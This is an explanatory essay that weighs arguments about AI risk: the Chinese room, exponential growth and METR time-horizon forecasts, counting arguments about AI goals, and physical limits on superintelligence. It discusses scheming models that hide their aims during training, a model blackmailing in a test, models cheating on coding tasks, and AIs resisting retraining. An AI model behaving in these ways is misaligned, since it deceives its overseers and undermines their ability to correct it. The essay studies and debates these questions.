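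In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle's story depends on the same trick. Following the program by hand slows the computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, just as waving the magnet by hand slows the waves until people no longer see them as light. Daniel Dennett goes further, treating speed as part of intelligence. He argues that a creature that works out what is happening too late to act on it is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

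Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett. His *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) considers very slow computing systems and concludes that slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or being conscious. This seems right. If visitors from another planet thought a thousand times faster than we do, it would not follow that we understand nothing. But Maudlin's point does not support Searle, because if a very slow system can think, people are mistaken to feel that the room's slowness is a reason to deny that it understands. Maudlin's paper mainly argues against the claim that a computer could be conscious merely by running a program.

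Searle replied that the comparison fails. A magnet produces waves whatever anybody calls it or uses it for, and physicists can trace every step from the moving magnet to the light. Symbols, he argued, have no physical effects of their own and, as symbols, can only lead to the next step of the program. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects that a running program does have effects, because it makes a machine do things. In a computer, each symbol is a pattern of electric charge, which is as physical as a magnet. Searle can accept this and say that the effects belong to the chips, since the same program would have different effects in a set of water pipes. The disagreement is about whether understanding depends on how a system's parts interact or on what the parts are, which no experiment with a magnet can settle.

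The luminous room does show that the intuition about the Chinese room is weak evidence. People would probably nearly always feel that nothing in the room understands Chinese, even if something in it did, since they would feel the same about a brain if they looked at it one neuron at a time. As the Churchlands say, no neuron of theirs understands English, although the whole brain does. Suppose people would have the feeling 99 percent of the time if nothing in the room understood Chinese and 95 percent of the time if something did. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, which would raise somebody's confidence that nothing in the room understands from 50 percent to 51 percent.

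Concluding that machines do understand would be just as bad a mistake. Physicists accept Maxwell's theory because it predicts how fast a wave must oscillate to be visible and because Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the 1880s. Nobody has a theory that predicts which computations would produce understanding. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They thought that manipulating symbols by rules was the wrong kind of computation and had more hope for networks that work like the brain. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who each do the work of one small part of such a network, and he again found it obvious that nobody and nothing there understood Chinese.

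Even if Searle is right that the machine in the Chinese room understands nothing, his argument doesn't show that AI will be incapable or harmless. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he disputes only the machine's understanding, not its capability. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a hospital is.

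### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Intuitive physics includes expectations about how things change, and people have particular trouble with exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. Most growth that people see, such as water filling a bath, instead adds roughly the same amount each minute.

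In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people extend an exponential series. In one version, participants saw an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the right answer. They underestimated more when the growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth did not improve their answers, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better than others.

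Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. In *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast reported that Americans in March 2020 thought of the coronavirus's growth as roughly linear, and that warning people about the bias raised their estimates. That looks more hopeful than the 1975 result, although a higher estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

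These studies show that people underestimate exponential growth, but they don't show whether any particular thing is growing exponentially. A forecaster who learned about the bias and raised every forecast would overshoot whenever growth was steady or slowing.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known growth curve in AI. The curve shows the models' "time horizon", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then tries each task about six times. METR uses the results to estimate how the agent's chance of success varies with the time a task takes a person, by fitting a curve. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's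 chance of success is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has been doubling at a fairly regular rate, but the rate depends on where one starts counting. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 and 88.6 days for those since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a rounded figure of four months, which is close to the rate since 2023. The formula for extending the trend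 is:

later horizon = present horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The longest horizon in the January report was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the horizon doubles 2.79 times in a year (365 ÷ 130.8), so it grows by a factor of 6.9.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
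|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

The three two-year forecasts range from less than two weeks of human work to about 40 weeks, assuming a 40-hour week. They all use the same organisation's data and the same starting point.

Someone who expects growth in fixed amounts would get a much lower figure. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes nine months later. Adding minutes at that pace gives about 11 hours by November 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

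In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who understood exponential growth well, extended METR's trend, allowed for the possibility that it was speeding up, and settled on 24 hours as her middle estimate for the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low. The new measurement was very uncertain, however, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

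### Extending the curve

A trend need not continue, however well it is measured, and this one also has measurement problems. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The growth rate is better established than the horizons, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

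The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from systems passing through this easier range.

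METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. It rejected a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it had seen no slowing. But a logistic curve shows hardly any slowing until late. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would give and L is the ceiling, then:

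logistic value = E ÷ (1 + E/L)

When E is 1 percent of the ceiling, L, the logistic value is about 1 percent below the exponential one. When E is 10 percent of L, the gap is 9 percent, which is too small to detect in a measurement as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. When E equals L, the logistic value is half the exponential one. Going from 10 percent of L to L takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 130.8 days each. A trend could therefore look exponential at the start of those 14 months and be half of what the exponential curve predicts by the end.

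Anyone who extends the curve assumes that whatever has driven the growth will continue at the same rate. Developers have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. They can increase it quickly only while it is a small part of their spending, so growth may slow once it is a large part. Physical law limits computation, so no such trend can continue forever, though the limit may be very far away. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

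The choice of tasks also matters. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

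## Arguments from physical law about what AI will do or cannot do

Physicists have tested their laws far more severely than anyone has tested intuitions about thinking rooms or growth curves, so a conclusion about AI that really followed from physics would deserve great trust. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on some of that trust when they compare the outcome of building superhuman AI to an ice cube melting. Sceptics also rely on it when they argue that limits on energy, prediction or experiment will keep AI from becoming very powerful.

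### Ice, lottery tickets and chess

The reasoning behind the easy call about ice, where the end is predictable and the path is not, goes like this:

1. Nearly all the states that the ice and water could reach have a property in common, which is that no ice is left.
2. Nothing in the way molecules move favours the exceptions.
3. So we should expect the ice to melt.

Physicists can quantify the first premise. A 20-gram ice cube absorbs about 6,700 joules as it melts. Dividing heat by temperature gives the change in entropy, which measures how many ways the molecules and their energy can be arranged. The ice gains about 24.5 joules per kelvin (6,700 ÷ 273) and the hot water, at 350 kelvin (77°C), loses about 19.1 (6,700 ÷ 350), so the total rises by about 5.4. Dividing this rise by Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, gives the exponent in the ratio of melted to frozen arrangements,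 which is about e^(4 × 10²³), a number with more than 10²³ digits.

Both theory and measurement support the second premise. Liouville's theorem, which follows from the laws of motion, says that a set of possible states of an isolated system keeps the same volume over time, so a large set of states cannot all evolve into a few rare arrangements of the molecules. For more than a century, measurements have also agreed with predictions that give every such state equal weight. The count for an isolated glass no longer applies if someone puts the glass in a freezer, which keeps removing energy and so turns the water to ice.

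A lottery ticket's result is easy to predict for a similar reason. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, and the organisers build a machine that gives every ball the same chance of being drawn.

The chess example works differently. It comes from *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prepared to accompany the book. We cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, but we can predict that it will beat us. Here the second premise is false, and that is why the prediction succeeds. Most sequences of legal moves would not beat a good player, and Stockfish wins by finding the rare ones that do. The program's record and the fact that it is designed to win justify the prediction.

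The chess example supports the claim that a superintelligence would achieve its aims, but it doesn't show what those aims would be. Yudkowsky and Soares need something like the ice argument to show that they would be bad for people. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less certain that it would choose to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers.

Even predicting what happens to ice takes some knowledge of the steps in between. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes this point about a ball rolling downhill. People know so well that the ball moves down at each point that they forget they ever reasoned about those points. Yudkowsky used to make such predictions sparingly, writing in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that some claims about the future seemed forced to him, but that these should be relatively rare. The book acknowledges that easy predictions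 can fail, and gives the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

MIRI argues on another of its web pages that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or it might like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. All of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent. According to this argument, if only a tiny fraction of the possible goals are good for people, a superintelligence will almost certainly have one of the others.

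This is a counting argument, and it needs a second premise like the one about molecules. The general rule is:

odds of an exception = (number of exceptions ÷ number of ordinary outcomes) × how strongly the process favours each exception

Physicists know that the last factor is 1 for ice, but AI developers design training to make it as large as they can. Suppose there are a million harmful goals for every harmless one. If training favours neither kind, the odds that the AI is harmless are one to a million. If training favours each harmless goal by a factor of ten million, the same count of goals gives odds of ten to one.

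It is also unclear how to count goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle "at random". How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
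- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities equally. Drawing a line or choosing an AI's goals "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. This problem doesn't arise for ice, because the laws of motion and many measurements single out one way of counting.

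A defender replied in the comments that friendly goals are a very small share of possible goals on almost any way of counting, unless someone builds friendliness into the count. That may well be true, but the same reasoning fails for animals. Most of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet mice have legs because natural selection favours having them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the AI argument to that of creationists who calculate that hardly any possible proteins work and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance. The calculation may be correct, but evolution does not pick proteins at random.

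### Belrose and Pope on memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test counting arguments on a case where the answer is already known. They mainly criticize a report by AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Carlsmith argued that there are more ways to be a schemer than an honest model, because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while an honest model needs fairly specific goals.

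Belrose and Pope apply the same argument to overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. They use an experiment that trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. About 10^430,096,561 different functions get all 992 examples right, and the share that also get half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. The network learned to add, although counting functions would lead us to expect it to fail on nearly every new problem.

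Networks can memorise their training examples without learning to handle new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These "poisoned" networks did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of networks that worked. Ordinary gradient descent avoided the bad solutions and, in one case, reached a network that was right 98.5 percent of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

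Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who replied, objected that they should have counted settings of the weights, because those are what gradient descent adjusts. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. If a network has n bits of weights and a function uses k of them, the remaining bits can take any value, which leaves 2^(n − k) settings. A function that needs ten fewer bits therefore has about 1,000 times as many settings. The rule for addition is short and a list of 100 million arbitrary answers is very long, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the network learns to add.

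With this correction, the parody no longer defeats the counting argument, but the case for bad goals becomes harder to prove. A defender now has to show that more weight-settings produce harmful goals than harmless ones, and nobody has calculated this for a real model. One critic in the same discussion compared the problem to a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every possible guess about the coin's chance of heads is wrong, but someone who has seen the results can be confident that it is close to 60 percent.

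Another reply is that goals are harder to test than addition. Giving a network a new sum shows whether it has only memorised its examples. But an AI that understood its situation would have a reason to give the right answers during training, whatever unintended goal it had. Training on behaviour would then do little to favour good goals over bad ones, and the factor in the formula could be close to 1 after all. This reply depends on the AI already having a long-term goal and the skill to hide it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity.

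Nobody knows how strongly training favours the goals that developers want, so predictions about AI can't be nearly certain in the way that predictions about the ice cube are. This is also a reason to doubt a figure as low as 0.1 percent. Good results on new sums are good evidence that a system has learned addition, but good test results are much weaker evidence about the goals of a system that could recognise a test.

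### Does the argument make predictions?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can yet refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI training, because it makes predictions only about superintelligence. Barnett and his colleagues also argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these models to sound friendly, so a model's friendly talk reveals little about its motives.

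Barnett and colleagues reply with a story about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Nobody should believe the cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone unless there is specific evidence, even though such a plot is possible and one could say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous.

By Bayes's rule, the cookies are almost no evidence of a colleague's intentions, because a generous colleague and a patient poisoner would both bring them. We trust the colleague because people have shared food at work countless times and hardly ever poisoned anyone, which makes the prior probability of poisoning very low. There is no such record for superintelligent AI. The example therefore shows that friendly behaviour barely changes the prior, which Yudkowsky and Soares could accept, since they and their critics disagree about what the prior should be.

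The record of current models doesn't settle the matter either. As evidence that AIs have "alien" drives, MIRI's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists worrying cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test, a model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these cases are rare and all too human. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that Grok had only been told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that hardly anyone would respond to that by playing Hitler. The dispute over the word "alien" matters less than it seems because, as one reader of the essay remarked, an AI would not need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a single person who became superintelligent might be dangerous too.

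Another reader defended the book's method, arguing that if some behaviour appears only in very capable systems, we should expect to see no examples today, and a logical argument can still be good. That is correct, but the argument about AI needs premises that have been tested. An engineer can show that a bridge built for ten-tonne lorries will collapse under a 100-tonne load without anyone driving across, because other people have tested the engineer's premises, such as the strength of steel.

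Some of its premises can be tested. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when they moved it, as one would expect if many goals fit the same training. But placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training games was enough to fix the problem. The result supports the premise that an AI can learn the wrong goal and counts somewhat against the idea that such errors are hard to correct, though the system was small and could not have hidden anything.

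Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through many stages in which it can resist control in some situations but not in others, so that developers can find and fix problems as they did with cars and planes. Nobody can yet test this prediction. In support of it, they point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is good evidence about models that developers could retrain at will, but applying it to systems that could prevent retraining requires a further argument, as does the opposite prediction.

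Each side has an interest in the answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that develops training for AI to automate work, and their essay begins by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, and its staff helped write a draft treaty. It also has a long-standing public position to defend. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a 2022 April Fool's Day post in which MIRI's co-founder announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". These interests are a good reason to check how each side chooses its examples, but they don't make either side's argument unsound.

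### Landauer's limit

Arguments that physics will hold AI back often begin with energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. The minimum exists because erasure reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

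| | Power | Most bits it could erase each second |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Large data centre | 1 gigawatt | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |

Even if the brain already worked at Landauer's limit, so that no machine could erase more bits per second on 20 watts, a one-gigawatt data centre that reached the limit could erase 50 million times as many. The limit would therefore rule out a superhuman AI the size of a wristwatch more easily than one the size of a building.

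Present-day chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at the limit. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. Ordinary engineering problems, such as current leaking through tiny transistors, will probably halt progress much sooner. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards might in principle use even less energy.

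No law of physics relates the number of bits a computer erases to its intelligence, so even an exact limit on computing does not give a limit on what an AI could work out. Yudkowsky has complained that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is a familiar size. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is bounded but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

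### Chaos and pinball

A limit on prediction looks more serious, because more computing power hardly helps. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates this limit for a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius (R) of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between disks (L) are 5 centimetres.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. The same happens at every bounce:

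error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error

If the starting error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the predicted path no longer shows whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path past that point.

Better instruments buy surprisingly little:

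extra bounces = log(improvement in measurement) ÷ log(growth of the error per bounce)

By Heninger's figure, each bounce multiplies the error by five, so a measurement a million times better lets someone predict eight or nine more bounces. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce. Knowing it to the width of an atom would postpone that to the twelfth.

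Heninger treats atomic precision as a limit that quantum mechanics imposes. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a much smaller starting error, small enough to predict roughly 22 bounces. But heat makes the atoms in the ball and the disks jiggle, so nobody could get close to that precision in practice. Predicting ten more bounces would also make little difference to his conclusion.

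How much chaos limits AI depends on how often anyone needs to predict a chaotic system. Heninger points out that expert pinball players score well by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that an AI could make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. A machine could also check the ball after every bounce and give it a small push, so that it would need to predict only one bounce at a time.

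The weather is also chaotic, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit for forecasting it at about two weeks. An AI that needed a dry day next year could not choose the date now, but it could wait for a good forecast, as farmers do. Chaos is an obstacle to a plan that depends on a single long, exact prediction and allows no corrections. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could foresee the course of a war a year ahead should explain why small accidents would not upset the forecast. Such accidents upset human plans too, so chaos does not show that people would win the war.

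### Falling apples and slow experiments

An AI also has to learn about the world before it can act on it. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about how much a very intelligent mind could learn from very little data. In a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours, stars begin to flicker, one per second, and each flicker carries one bit. The message lasts about a month and a half, and another arrives every ten years. People work out that the messages are frames of a sort of film from a universe with different physics, and by the third frame they have a good theory of that physics. Much later they learn that the senders are not very intelligent and think far more slowly than people do. The humans talk their way onto the senders' internet and persuade someone there to mix some vials that arrived in the mail, which produces tiny machines that the humans control.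 The contact takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

The humans stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for humanity. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though not necessarily as its leading hypothesis.

titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, argues that three frames could not reveal even Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law says that any two masses attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each of them about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. On the film, the apples simply fall side by side, which looks like evidence that they do not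 attract each other. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence for general relativity was harder still to get, since it included a shift of less than a thousandth of a degree in starlight passing the sun during an eclipse.

Many other theories fit the film equally well. The ground might pull on everything near it, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The frames might not show a real apple. titotal illustrates this with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics programs that contain no law of gravity.

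Yudkowsky's claim is more modest than the one titotal refutes, because thinking of a theory takes less evidence than confirming it. The spaceship slightly supports his claim, since Einstein started from the idea that people in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. But a hypothesis with countless rivals is of little practical use. The humans in the story could affect the aliens only because they found out which of their ideas were right from later frames, and then from the aliens' own internet. Yudkowsky has also rejected weak support for his claim. In a discussion under *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, he agreed with a critic that a program which had found physical laws in data was mostly a "rigged demo", because its makers had told it what kind of law to look for.

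The dispute over the apple leaves a practical limit that has nothing to do with webcams. Some experiments take a fixed time, and thinking faster does not shorten them:

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + waiting time

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of them for thinking and six for waiting while cells grow and patients respond. An AI that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about two minutes, but the waiting would still take six years, so the whole project would be only 1.7 times faster.

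An AI might shorten the six years by choosing better experiments, running many at once, or skipping any whose results were already published. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more to work with than two or three pictures. Physics sets a minimum time for some experiments, such as growing a given kind of cell, but that minimum doesn't show how many experiments a new weapon or medicine requires. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* found no significant lower bound on how long AI would need to reach superhuman ability.

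### What physics leaves open

Known physics settles some questions about AI. Any AI will need energy and will give off heat. Its signals will travel no faster than light, so an AI spread across the world could not react everywhere at once. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the other side of the earth. An AI will also not predict a long run of chaotic bounces, or learn about something from data unconnected to it. Physics does allow human-level intelligence on 20 watts, because human brains achieve it.

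*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence is very unlikely to overturn known physical laws, and that its inventions might therefore look familiar. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use technology that people did not realise those laws allowed. These views conflict less than they seem to, because known laws can allow inventions that people do not foresee. A refrigerator breaks no law of nature, but an ancient blacksmith could not have imagined one. Similarly, anybody can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but as MIRI points out, even Stockfish does not compute all their consequences.

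Another easy call Quirk found in the book is that someone will eventually do anything that looks physically possible. But physical possibility doesn't determine when people will do something, or whether they will choose to. A city on the moon would break no physical law, but nobody has built one, because it would cost a lot and few people want to live there. Whether anyone builds a superintelligence also depends on money, demand and politics, including whether governments agree to the treaty that MIRI wants. The laws of thermodynamics apply equally to helpful and harmful AIs, and what a superintelligence would try to do depends on its training.

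## Judging what an AI can do from what people can do

Anyone who can translate a contract from French can also order lunch in French. People expect AI abilities to follow the same pattern. If a model passes a hard exam, they expect it to manage easier work of the same kind, and if it gets a child's question wrong, they conclude that it must be weak. Enthusiasts and people alarmed about AI tend to cite its impressive successes, while sceptics cite its silly mistakes.

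### Why the inference works for people

Examiners use a mathematical version of this reasoning, called item response theory, to estimate how good a student is. It puts students and questions on a single scale. In one common form:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a strong student has an ability of 2 and a weak student has an ability of −1. Both try an easy question with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2.

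| Result | Strong student | Weak student | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 98% | 73% | 1.3 in favour of "strong" |
| Hard question right | 50% | 5% | 11 in favour of "strong" |
| Easy question wrong | 2% | 27% | 15 in favour of "weak" |
| Hard question wrong | 50% | 95% | 1.9 in favour of "weak" |

Answering a hard question correctly or getting an easy one wrong is strong evidence of how able a person is, while getting a hard question wrong or an easy one right is weak evidence. Teachers and employers who judge people by one impressive success or one basic mistake are therefore often right.

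The calculation assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone. This is roughly true of people, who have similar brains, learn addition before calculus, and tend to do well on many kinds of mental test if they do well on one. A language model learns from text on every subject mixed together and has never had to walk or pick up a cup, so there is no particular reason to expect the same questions to be easy for it.

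Until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so anyone who talked sensibly about medicine could be expected to have an adult's other abilities too. It is hard to remember while talking to an AI that this expectation may not apply to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

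### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed long ago that the tasks that are hard for computers differ from those that are hard for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, quote Steven Pinker's version of it, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

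Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain does this so smoothly that people do not notice how much work it takes. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels difficult because people are not very good at it, so how hard it feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

The paradox describes a tendency, not a limit on what machines can do. Robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but self-driving cars are an exception and have reached mass-scale deployment. Driving requires seeing and moving, which the paradox suggests should be hard for machines.

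Language models' abilities are also uneven across text tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam in operations management but could not count the r's in "strawberry". Unlike a person, who sees each letter, a language model receives text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so it has to work out the spelling from other things it has learned. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 experiment with management consultants. GPT-4 made the consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

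### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the main study of this kind of judgment. It uses the term "human generalization function" for how people infer, from an AI's answer to one question, how it will do on others. These inferences matter because people usually decide which jobs to give a model after trying it on only a few.

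A standard test asks every model the same questions. If p(x) is the share of the test devoted to question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it does not, then:

score on a fixed test = sum of p(x) × t(x)

In real use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. If h(x) is the share of the work that question x makes up once they have chosen, then:

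score in use = sum of h(x) × t(x)

A model that correctly answers every question its rival does, and more, cannot score lower on a fixed test, but it can score lower in use.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. The same user sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus and trusts it with all three subjects. If each subject makes up a third of the work, the stronger model gets two thirds of it right.

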